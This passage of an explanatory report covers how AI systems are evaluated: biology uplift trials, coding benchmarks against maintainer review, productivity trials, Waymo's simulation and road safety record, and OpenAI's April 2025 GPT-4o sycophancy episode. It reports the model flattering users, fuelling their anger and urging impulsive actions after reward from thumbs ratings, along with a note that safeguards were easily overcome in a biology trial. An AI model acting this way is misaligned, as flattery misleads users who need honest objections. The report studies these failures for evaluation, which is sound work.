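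| Participants know whether they have AI | Unavoidable, but the assessors did not know | Concealing the groups from assessors and analysts |
| The tasks cover only one route to the goal | One fixed set of tasks | Shared libraries of tasks that cover more routes |

Other difficulties are harder to fix. Researchers can't recruit the malicious people they are most worried about, so they use students or professionals with different motives. Working without AI is also becoming an artificial condition as ordinary search engines incorporate it. Security or commercial secrecy keeps some results from the public. Of the 16 studies the practitioners discussed, three were never expected to be published.

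Several practitioners said that studies often confuse how well people use AI now with how well they will use it after a few years of practice. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know the second, but a trial can directly measure only the first.

One of the 33 guidelines in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) is to claim a new effect only when the p-value is below 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05. (The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the AI had no effect.) The gain in growing cells would not meet this threshold even among the people who attended regularly, where the p-value was 0.025. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but makes real dangers easier to miss, which can be the worse error in safety research.

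### More skilled or determined users

The trial may understate what models can do for a highly motivated person. Participants could not study outside their sessions, had at most 156 hours, and had only pay and a bonus as reasons to persist. A determined person could practise for a year, learn which questions get good answers, and use software that others have built around the models. The trial also did not include trained biologists, who might gain more than beginners because they can recognise bad advice and ask better questions.

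Other features of the trial made success easier than it would be elsewhere. Participants had a stocked laboratory, so they did not have to obtain materials. The researchers had simplified some tasks and separated them, so nobody had to complete a whole project. The models also lacked the classifiers that a member of the public would encounter, though that may matter less than it seems, because in the study by Zhang's team about 90% of participants with AI gave no indication that safeguards had been difficult to overcome.

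Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that biosecurity professionals rely too much on people's lack of laboratory experience to prevent misuse, since the simplest routes to it need only basic skills. The trial partly supports them, because five people with almost no experience completed the core tasks using only the internet, but 71 others in the same group did not, despite eight weeks of nearly full access to a good laboratory.

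### Newer models

Models have improved a great deal since the trial, but most of the evidence about how much that matters still comes from benchmarks. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the planning mistakes the researchers had found in the transcripts, and that they handle badly written questions better. This result is in silico, but it is more informative than a general exam score because it concerns errors that had held people back.

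SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found OpenAI's newest flagship model highly capable on biology benchmarks, though its results were mixed compared with its predecessors' and showed no distinct jump. Developers are making the tests more like laboratory work. The 100 tasks in OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* use raw data from routine experiments, including failed ones, whereas earlier benchmarks used tidy figures chosen for publication. Such a test could show whether a model can interpret a beginner's confusing results, but not whether the beginner would think to share them with the model.

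No laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have been published yet. The forecasters expected 7% of the model group to complete the core tasks if researchers repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% if they repeated it in 2030. They made these predictions before the transcript analysis appeared, and its findings are a reason to expect higher percentages.

A repeat trial of the same size could easily be inconclusive again. If 6.6% of people succeed without models, a trial would need about 640 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, or nearly 1,100 under the stricter significance threshold that Kelly and colleagues recommend. Researchers could use fewer participants if they decided in advance to make progress through the steps the main outcome, or if they gave participants more time so that more of them finished.

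## AI coding tools and working programmers

Few of the beginners in the biology laboratory finished their tasks, so researchers had little to count. Programmers finish tasks every day, and the software that stores their code records each change and what happened to it. Researchers can therefore compare an AI tool's benchmark score with its effect on individual tasks and on released products.

Programmers usually keep a project's code in a shared store called a repository. Someone who wants to change the code submits a pull request, which is a proposed set of edits. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the code, reads it and may ask for corrections before merging it into the project or rejecting it.

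### What a coding benchmark checks

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, has 500 problems from 12 open-source projects. Each problem is a real bug report or request that someone has since resolved. The model receives it along with the code as it stood at the time, and writes a change. A program then runs stored tests on the changed code, and the model gets credit if they pass.

OpenAI points out that the tests in a pull request check one particular solution, so they may reject a different one that also works. They can also pass a poor change, because they check only what someone thought to test. A maintainer also considers whether the change breaks something elsewhere, follows the project's conventions, and will make sense to the next person who edits it.

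METR (2026) compared how often AI models' code changes passed SWE-bench's tests with how often project maintainers would merge them. Four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 changes by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, without being told where the changes came from. The models' changes passed the tests on about 56% of the problems. Judging from the published figures, the maintainers would have merged the changes on about 21%.

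Maintainers' verdicts also vary. When METR gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, they accepted only 68%. Measured against that 68%, the models' score rises from 21% to a little over 30%, still 24 percentage points below their test score. After this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. Some of these were badly written or ignored the project's standards, while others broke other code or did not fix the problem. The tests rejected valid changes less often. Maintainers reviewed failed changes for 27 problems and found a valid change for only one of them.

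The models had one attempt, whereas people usually revise their work after a maintainer comments, so METR doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do. But the maintainers were told to overlook missing tests, which made the changes easier to accept.

A change that a maintainer would reject may still save a programmer time if it needs only small repairs, but one that looks right and has a hidden fault may waste more time than it saves. Reviewing finished changes can't show which happens more often, so METR also timed programmers at work.

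### The 2025 trial on programmers' own projects

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. The 16 experienced programmers in the trial had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. Each listed real tasks from their project, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. All the programmers recorded their screens and reported how long they spent on each task, including time spent on reviewers' corrections.

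Earlier trials in companies had counted output instead. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, combined three of them, with 4,867 programmers, and found that access to AI autocomplete raised the number of completed tasks by 26%. A count like this can rise because people divide the same work into smaller pieces. Becker's team avoided that problem by fixing the tasks before the coin flip and measuring

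change in time = E[ time with AI allowed ] / E[ time with AI forbidden ] − 1.

The programmers completed 246 tasks and took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the researchers adjusted for the tasks with AI happening to be somewhat harder, based on the programmers' own forecasts.

Before starting, the programmers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had reduced their time by 20%. On average, a task that took 119 minutes with AI would have taken about 100 minutes without it, but by the programmers' estimate it would have taken 149. Outside experts were further off, with economists forecasting a 39% reduction and machine learning specialists 38%.

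The programmers were much better at judging which tasks would take longest. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. They misjudged the difference AI made, which they could not observe because they did each task only once. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and they may have taken this to mean that they were working faster.

This misjudgement may also have contributed to the slowdown. The programmers could choose not to use the AI, but in the screen recordings they used it on about 84% of the tasks where it was allowed. They would probably have stopped if they had known it was slowing them down.

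The recordings show that programmers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing instructions, waiting for output and checking it. They were also idle slightly more. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the programmers already knew them well, so the AI had less to add. The slowdown was greater on tasks they knew better, though with 16 people such comparisons are only suggestive.

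Most of the programmers were new to Cursor, which is a common objection to the study. But those who had used it before were slowed about as much, and the researchers saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. That doesn't rule out a benefit after months of practice. Becker and colleagues also warned against applying the result to unfamiliar code, small new projects or later models. The study is good evidence about how early-2025 tools affected experts working on mature projects, and about how unreliable those experts' impressions were.

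### When programmers won't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that the returning programmers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new programmers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include the possibility that AI had no effect.

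METR considers even these estimates unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the trial to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

A programmer has, say, ten tasks that each take two hours by hand. AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the others, so the total falls from 20 hours to 15, or by 25%. If the programmer withholds three of the five tasks that AI speeds up from a trial, the trial covers the other seven, and the measured total falls from 14 hours to 12, or by only 14%.

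That comparison would still be fair for the seven submitted tasks. Abandoning tasks after the coin flip is a worse problem, because the two groups of tasks are then no longer alike. One programmer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. If people mainly abandoned the longest no-AI tasks, working without AI would look faster than it was. Time was also harder to measure, because some programmers worked on something else while an AI agent ran. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to give up AI.

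Once nearly everyone uses a tool, the people still willing to work without it are likely to be those who gain least from it. They may also be somewhat out of practice at working without it, as the Polish endoscopists may have been. METR has considered assigning each programmer to use AI for all tasks or for none. Programmers would then have no reason to withhold particular tasks from the study, but more of them might refuse to join.

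A newer design avoids the refusals by giving everyone AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to use either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. They had eight hours of working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes (further trains) an AI model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. The pilot measures what a newer model adds on one task with an easily measured goal. It can't show how much either model helps compared with having no AI.

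### A company that set out to double its output

When programmers at a company start using AI at different times, researchers can compare them without asking anyone to give it up. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 programmers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The average number of pull requests per active programmer rose by a factor of 2.09, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

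To estimate AI's share of this rise, the researchers compared each person's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. Output rose by about 12% when a programmer first used AI, and the gain grew with use, reaching a factor of about 1.5 by April 2026. The rest of the increase was shared by everyone in the same months, so the method can't separate the effects of better models from other changes in the company. He and colleagues conclude that AI multiplied output by between 1.5 and 2.09.

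The lower end of that range is uncertain because most of the estimated gain depends on the link between heavier AI use and higher output, and people with more work to submit may use AI more. Two other statistical methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI, put the average effect of adoption at about 14% and 18%, but neither was statistically significant by the usual standard. He et al. think these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

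The programmers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The company was an unusually favourable place for AI, with no limit on spending. Its monthly spending per programmer on Claude Code, an AI coding tool, rose from $42 in July 2025 to $856 by April 2026.

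The gain was about 44% in repositories created since 2022, but only 12% in older ones, which was not clearly different from zero. This is consistent with the poor results on mature projects in the 2025 trial. That trial may also have been too short to detect gains that come with long use, but this would explain a small benefit better than a slowdown.

The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (reverts) did not rise, so there was no sign of a sudden fall in quality. But a revert happens only when someone notices a fault and decides to undo the whole change. The researchers estimated that pull requests that fixed bugs rose by a factor of 2.6, compared with 1.8 for all pull requests. The records don't show whether these fixes repaired old faults or new ones that AI had introduced.

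Reviewers could not keep up. The company's pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. The company's target counted merged pull requests the same way whether a person had read them carefully, approved them without comment or never seen them.

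### From written code to released software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined records of more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, with Microsoft's data on who used AI tools. They matched each new AI user with a similarly active programmer from the same week a year earlier. Matching within the same year could have skewed the comparison, because many programmers who appeared not to use AI may have been using it privately.

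AI autocomplete raised the number of commits, which are saved bundles of related changes, by about 40%. Adding agents that edit code while the programmer watches brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. The effect of all three together shrank at each step towards a finished product:

| Measure of output | Level with all three kinds of tool, relative to no AI |
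|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Programmers chose when to start using AI, and some may have started because they were about to begin a large project. To account for this, the researchers matched people on their activity over the previous 12 weeks and tried the same method on coding tools without AI. Their autocomplete estimate is also compatible with the 26% from the randomised trials, given the uncertainty in that figure. This supports the method for autocomplete, the oldest kind of tool, but there is no such check for agents, which account for most of the increase.

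The shrinking effect is what one would expect if people still have to do the work that follows the coding. METR (2026) gives a formula for how faster coding affects an AI researcher's total output:

total gain = [ β*g*^(σ−1) + (1 − β) ]^(1/(σ−1)).

Here β is the share of working time spent coding before AI, *g* is how many times faster coding has become, and σ measures how easily extra code can make up for a lack of other work. If half the time was spent coding and AI makes coding three times as fast, output doubles when σ is 2. When σ is close to 0, every project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions, and output rises by a factor of only 1.5. Even instant coding would then at most double output, because the other half of the work would take as long as before. Demirer and colleagues estimated a similar quantity at 0.25 for software production, which is near the low end, where faster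 coding raises output least.

A count of releases doesn't show how much each one contains, so a 30% rise could understate the gain. The study therefore also covered four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. More new apps appeared in most of them from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not rise in any. The additional apps may be poor, or people may be slow to find them. The marketplaces also exclude software that companies write for themselves, so the study would miss any benefits from AI there.

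AI can also speed up work that was hardly worth doing, so METR (2026) surveyed people about the value AI added as well as the speed. The distinction is useful, but the answers should be treated with the same caution as the programmers' beliefs about their speed in the 2025 trial. Value is also harder to check than speed, which can be timed.

### Is the gap closing or moving to review?

It appears to be doing both. The strongest sign that it is closing is the growing length of the tasks models can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defined a model's time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. It measures the difficulty of the task, not how long the model runs. The best models' horizon was about an hour in March 2025. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains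 Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), METR's original chart showed the horizon doubling every four months. At that pace, a one-hour horizon in March 2025 would have passed 24 hours by November 2026. That month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported continued rapid progress on a set of tasks that now includes much longer ones.

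The tasks in the 2025 trial took about two hours on average, which was longer than the horizon of the models at the time but is probably far shorter than that of current models. Given this and the later estimates, a repeat of the trial with current tools would be unlikely to find the same slowdown.

The exact horizons are less certain than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, a systematic error in the human times could move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 10 hours could really be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours.

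The gains are clearest on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and models do less well where success depends on judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Deciding whether a change belongs in a project also takes judgement, so a long horizon doesn't mean a maintainer can skip the review.

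The delay now appears in review. At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same author. The evidence from open-source projects is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in AI projects on GitHub, people reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and typically about 8 percentage points fewer of those with a trace. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, so a few very active contributors may account for it.

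A company can shorten the review queue by letting software review more of the code, but the safety of doing so depends on how many faults human reviewers would have caught. In METR's comparison, which used models from 2024 and 2025, maintainers rejected about half of the changes that had passed every stored test, even after allowing for the maintainers' own inconsistency. That share may be lower today, because automated reviewers can do more than run stored tests and newer models write better code. He's data can't show whether more automated review is safe, because a fault that nobody notices never leads to a revert.

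## Driverless cars in simulation and on public roads

A person or another program can check AI-written code before anyone uses it, but driving software has to act within a fraction of a second, and a driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel to correct it. Other drivers, cyclists and pedestrians are the people who most affect the result, so a simulation has to include them too.

### Recorded drives, simulated traffic and closed tracks

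Most of the public evidence comes from Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, and runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Its engineers use simulation, staged tests and driving on public roads. On a closed track, they can push a dummy pedestrian into the path of a real car. In simulation, they can run the same scene thousands of times, but they have to model the car's sensors and brakes instead of using real ones. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) explains that the company considers neither simulation nor actual driving sufficient by itself.

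Some simulations start from a recorded drive. During road tests, a trained operator takes over if something looks dangerous, and engineers then want to know whether the car would have crashed without help. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes a method in which they restart the software in simulation with the car's position and speed just before the takeover, then check whether the simulated car ever overlaps the recorded position of another road user.

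An overlap between cars in the simulation doesn't always mean they would have crashed on the road. Suppose the operator drove on at a steady 30 mph, with another car 20 metres behind at the same speed. In the simulation, the software brakes instead, slowing the car by 3 metres per second every second. The recorded car behind keeps its speed because its driver had no reason to brake, and it runs into the simulated car in less than four seconds. A real driver would probably have seen the brake lights and slowed. Waymo therefore simulates other road users' responses where necessary, using a model of ordinary human behaviour.

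If the simulated drivers react too little, the test shows crashes that would not happen on real roads. Drivers who react too well prevent crashes the software would otherwise have caused, which makes it look safer than it is, much as the simulated patients in Bean's study made chatbots look more helpful than they were. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) found that real drivers brake harder as a collision approaches, while the simulated drivers in two existing systems mostly kept accelerating, so software tested against them would be tuned to crashes that rarely happen that way.

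Engineers also need a standard for judging the results, because some crashes are unavoidable. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) covers more than 13,000 scenarios for San Francisco and Phoenix, and compares the software with a model of a sober driver who always watches the hazard. That is a demanding standard for the last seconds before a crash, but the model driver starts from the situation the software is already in, so the comparison can't show whether a careful person would have avoided that situation.

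This could matter for a collision with a pedestrian that Education Week (2026) reported. Waymo said that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the pedestrian at about 14 mph, faster than its car did. If the model began with the Waymo car's own speed, it can't show whether a careful driver would have been driving more slowly. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, is investigating how the cars behave around schools, including whether they keep to speed limits.

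### Replaying fatal crashes

Simulation can safely test driving software in crashes that killed people. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) started with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. An outside engineering firm, which did not know that its client was Waymo, reconstructed the vehicles' movements from police reports, photographs and other evidence. The researchers excluded crashes that lacked records or did not fit the software's operating conditions, such as those on roads with speed limits above 45 mph, which left 72 crashes.

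In each simulation, Waymo's software replaced one human driver. In 52 simulations, it replaced the driver whose unexpected action began the crash, and it avoided all 52 crashes. In the other 39, it had to respond to someone else's action. It avoided 32 of those crashes and reduced the severity of four. In one of the four, the impact speed fell from 39 to 13 mph, and the estimated risk of serious injury fell from 11% to 0.7%. The remaining three crashes were unchanged, and in all three another vehicle hit the car from behind.

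The other road user in these simulations did not react. Scanlon and colleagues chose this because it made the test harder, since real drivers often brake before a collision. It also meant they did not have to guess how people who had died in real crashes would have responded to a different car.

The perfect score in the first group is less impressive than it sounds, because many of those crashes began when someone ran a red light, turned without enough room or drifted out of the lane, and the software only had to drive normally. Scanlon's sample also includes only cases in which a human had failed. It can't include a crash that software would cause and a person would not, so the results can't be used to estimate how many deaths driverless cars would prevent overall. The early studies of computer-aided mammography had the same weakness, because they counted how many missed cancers the software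 could mark.

### How many miles it takes to measure a rare harm

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety by driving alone. Let *F* be the probability of a death in any one mile. The chance of driving *n* miles without a death is

(1 − *F*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*Fn*).

To claim with 95% confidence that the death rate is below *F*, this chance must be no more than 5%, so that cars with a rate of *F* would seldom have such a clean record. Setting it equal to 0.05 gives

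*n* = ln(20) / *F* ≈ 3 / *F*.

The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Driverless cars would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to give strong evidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Even a safe fleet could easily fail this test. Cars as safe as human drivers would average three deaths over that distance, and cars with half the human death rate would have only a 22% chance of completing it without a death. After one death, the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles.

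The same rule applies to other rare harms. To show that a chatbot gives dangerous advice in fewer than one in 100,000 conversations, a developer would need to check about 300,000 conversations and find no cases. AMIE's 100 supervised chats could rule out only rates above about 3%.

Showing that cars are better than people by a particular amount takes much longer. If *h* is the human rate and *r* is the cars' lower rate, the distance needed is roughly

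*n* = *r* × (2.49 / (*h* − *r*))²,

where 2.49 is the value for 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The gap between the rates is squared, so a gap a quarter as large needs at least 16 times as many miles. If the cars' death rate is 20% below the human rate, the formula gives 11 billion miles. If it is 5% below, the answer is 215 billion.

Harms that happen more often need less driving:

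| What the test has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for humans, if no events occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate 20% lower than for humans | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticizes such calculations for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The inaccuracy has little effect on the 11 billion figure, since about 100 people would die over that distance. It matters more when the cars are much safer than human drivers and the result depends on a few deaths.

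*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post by a safety researcher, criticises Kalra and Paddock for ignoring everything about a car except its mileage. Nobody would put a car on the road without earlier tests, so the researcher's team calculates how much safe driving adds to the confidence those tests provide. This approach is more realistic, but strong safety claims remain hard to prove. The result depends heavily on how confident people were beforehand, and a change to the car or its use can weaken the older evidence.

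### Waymo's record on the road

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crash rate on roads other than freeways with that of human drivers in the same areas. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. The rate of crashes in which any vehicle's airbag opened was also 82% lower. Both figures include crashes that were another driver's fault.

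The reduction varies a great deal by type of crash:

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| Involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Involving a motorcycle | 43 | 8 |

The pattern is broadly consistent with the reconstructed fatal crashes, where the software also did well with pedestrians but could do nothing when another vehicle hit the car from behind. The road data don't separate striking cars from struck ones, so they can't confirm that this explains the smaller reduction in rear-end crashes.

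Waymo adjusts the human crash rate for location because crashes are more common in dense districts. In a hypothetical city, people have eight crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and they do 20% of their driving downtown, so their average is 3.2. If the taxis do 80% of their driving downtown, the fair comparison is 6.8, the rate people would have if they drove in the same places.

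The second adjustment is for crashes that never reach police records. NHTSA estimates that these make up 32% of crashes with injuries, while Waymo has to report all of its own crashes. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 instead of 3.77, and the reduction would still be 74%, compared with 82%. Waymo doesn't make this correction for airbag crashes or serious injuries, which probably makes human drivers look better than they are.

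The mileage data still don't allow an adjustment for time of day, and the human rate includes drunk drivers and old cars. Including them makes sense for estimating what happens when taxis like these replace today's drivers, but the comparison then doesn't show that the software is safer than a sober, careful person. Newer vehicles seem to explain little of the gap. Waymo cites research with the insurer Swiss Re, over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than recent models with human drivers.

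The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, made its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes, then judged which of the remaining crashes a person would normally have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

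The injury figure is very close to Waymo's own, which makes it more convincing. But the results for individual cities are less consistent. IIHS found 35% fewer reportable crashes in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the cars had driven few miles. Waymo's figures show 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco and 84% fewer in Austin. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they counted different crashes over different years, but a single percentage for each city would be misleading.

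IIHS also criticised the federal data because companies have to report crashes but not mileage. Only Waymo volunteered its driverless mileage, so IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for any other company. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that an insurance industry association asked for claims data on how often losses occur, how large they are and what causes them.

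### Whether the record covers deaths

Waymo's total in June was just short of RAND's 275 million miles, and the cars have probably passed it since. This doesn't yet show that they cause fewer deaths. The 275 million figure applies only if nobody died, and Waymo doesn't publish deaths separately from serious injuries. The figure is also based on a national death rate that includes freeways and country roads. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to test for a difference in deaths.

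The closest evidence on deaths comes from crashes that caused a serious injury or a death. Waymo reports 95% fewer of these than expected, or about three instead of 58. With so few crashes, the confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 85% to one of 99%. A reduction this large probably means fewer deaths, but the remaining crashes could be unusually deadly.

These totals also combine many versions of the software. Safe miles driven by earlier versions could mask a fault in the newest one, especially if the fault has not yet caused a crash.

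### Stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users would do. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed, reports that a car with this software would stop for a bus, wrongly classify itself as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to get out of the way.

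The feature for making way had not caused this problem until it was combined with the new predictions. Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, and the company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. The fault would therefore not show up in the crash figures, although a child could have been hurt.

The violations continued after the update. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus had active signals. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how the worker, in Michigan, answered "No" and the car drove past while children were boarding. A simulation in which the remote worker always answered correctly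 would not have revealed this failure.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the repair. St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, reports totals of 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, along with Waymo's statement that it has had no school bus citation since March.

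Human drivers break this law often. Five other vehicles passed the same bus on 12 January, and School Bus Fleet reports that Austin's schools recorded thousands of violations in the school year, the vast majority by people. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo said after the update that its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. The violation totals don't show whether this is true, because people drive past far more buses than Waymo's cars do. A fair comparison would divide each group's violations by the number of stopped buses it met.

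### From the road back to the simulator

According to Scanlon and colleagues, Waymo considers adding every collision it observes to its library of test scenarios. It also reviews the simulated crashes that follow operators' takeovers to check whether the library already covers the situations that led to them. The school bus cases show why such a library should include traffic violations as well as crashes.

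To make a useful test from one of these cases, engineers can first run the old software on the reconstructed scene. If the software stops correctly in the simulator but drove on in the street, the simulation is missing something important. Once the simulation reproduces the failure, engineers can vary the scene, for example by moving the bus or adding a car behind, and run every later version of the software on the whole set of scenes. Without these variations, they could end up with a fix that works only for one street and one bus. Scanlon and colleagues similarly warn against judging the software on their 72 crashes alone, since developers might fit the design too closely to them.

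The January failure needs a different test, with a simulated remote worker who sometimes gives the wrong answer. Engineers would also have to decide what the car should do when that answer conflicts with what its cameras show.

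## ChatGPT's April 2025 update and how chatbots behave after release

A chatbot's failures can be harder to spot than a driverless car passing a stopped school bus, because a person may enjoy a conversation that serves them badly. Users' ratings may therefore not reveal the problem. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered its users. OpenAI had tested it on stored material and with real users, but neither test led the company to stop the release.

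OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April 2025, describes answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous", a behaviour AI researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May, adds that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

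### What OpenAI changed and what its tests showed

Late in a chatbot's training, the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers that rate highly. The rating combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It also changed the model's memory of past conversations and its training data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI reported no results from retraining the model with each change left out in turn, so we don't know how much the signal from the buttons contributed.

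Before release, OpenAI ran in silico tests, which it calls offline evaluations, of the model's maths, coding, personality and general usefulness. It also ran safety tests, mostly for harm by malicious users. Experts on its staff spent time talking to the model. Finally, the company ran an A/B test, giving one version to some users and another to others, then comparing the results.

The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though their concerns were partly about tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported flattery. OpenAI chose to launch because of the users' response, and later said this was "the wrong call".

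The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### Why the test on real users missed the fault

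An A/B test is a field evaluation, and if the company assigns users at random, it is also a randomised trial. OpenAI measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and usage patterns. The new version may have improved all of these. But OpenAI had also trained it on thumbs ratings, so a test that counted those ratings was unlikely to reveal a fault caused by pleasing people too much.

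In a hypothetical set of 1,000 conversations, 50 users describe a bad plan and need to hear an objection. The old model objects in 30 of those cases and the new one in 10. If users give a thumbs-up to 70% of agreeable answers and 50% of objections, the number of thumbs-up in these 50 conversations rises from 29 to 33. The A/B test would show a small improvement, although 20 more users did not get the objection they needed. Grading the same conversations for missing objections would have revealed the problem without more users or a longer test.

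A test on stored prompts could also have caught the sycophancy, so the episode doesn't show that only real use can reveal it. OpenAI had discussed the risk but had no test for it among its release checks.

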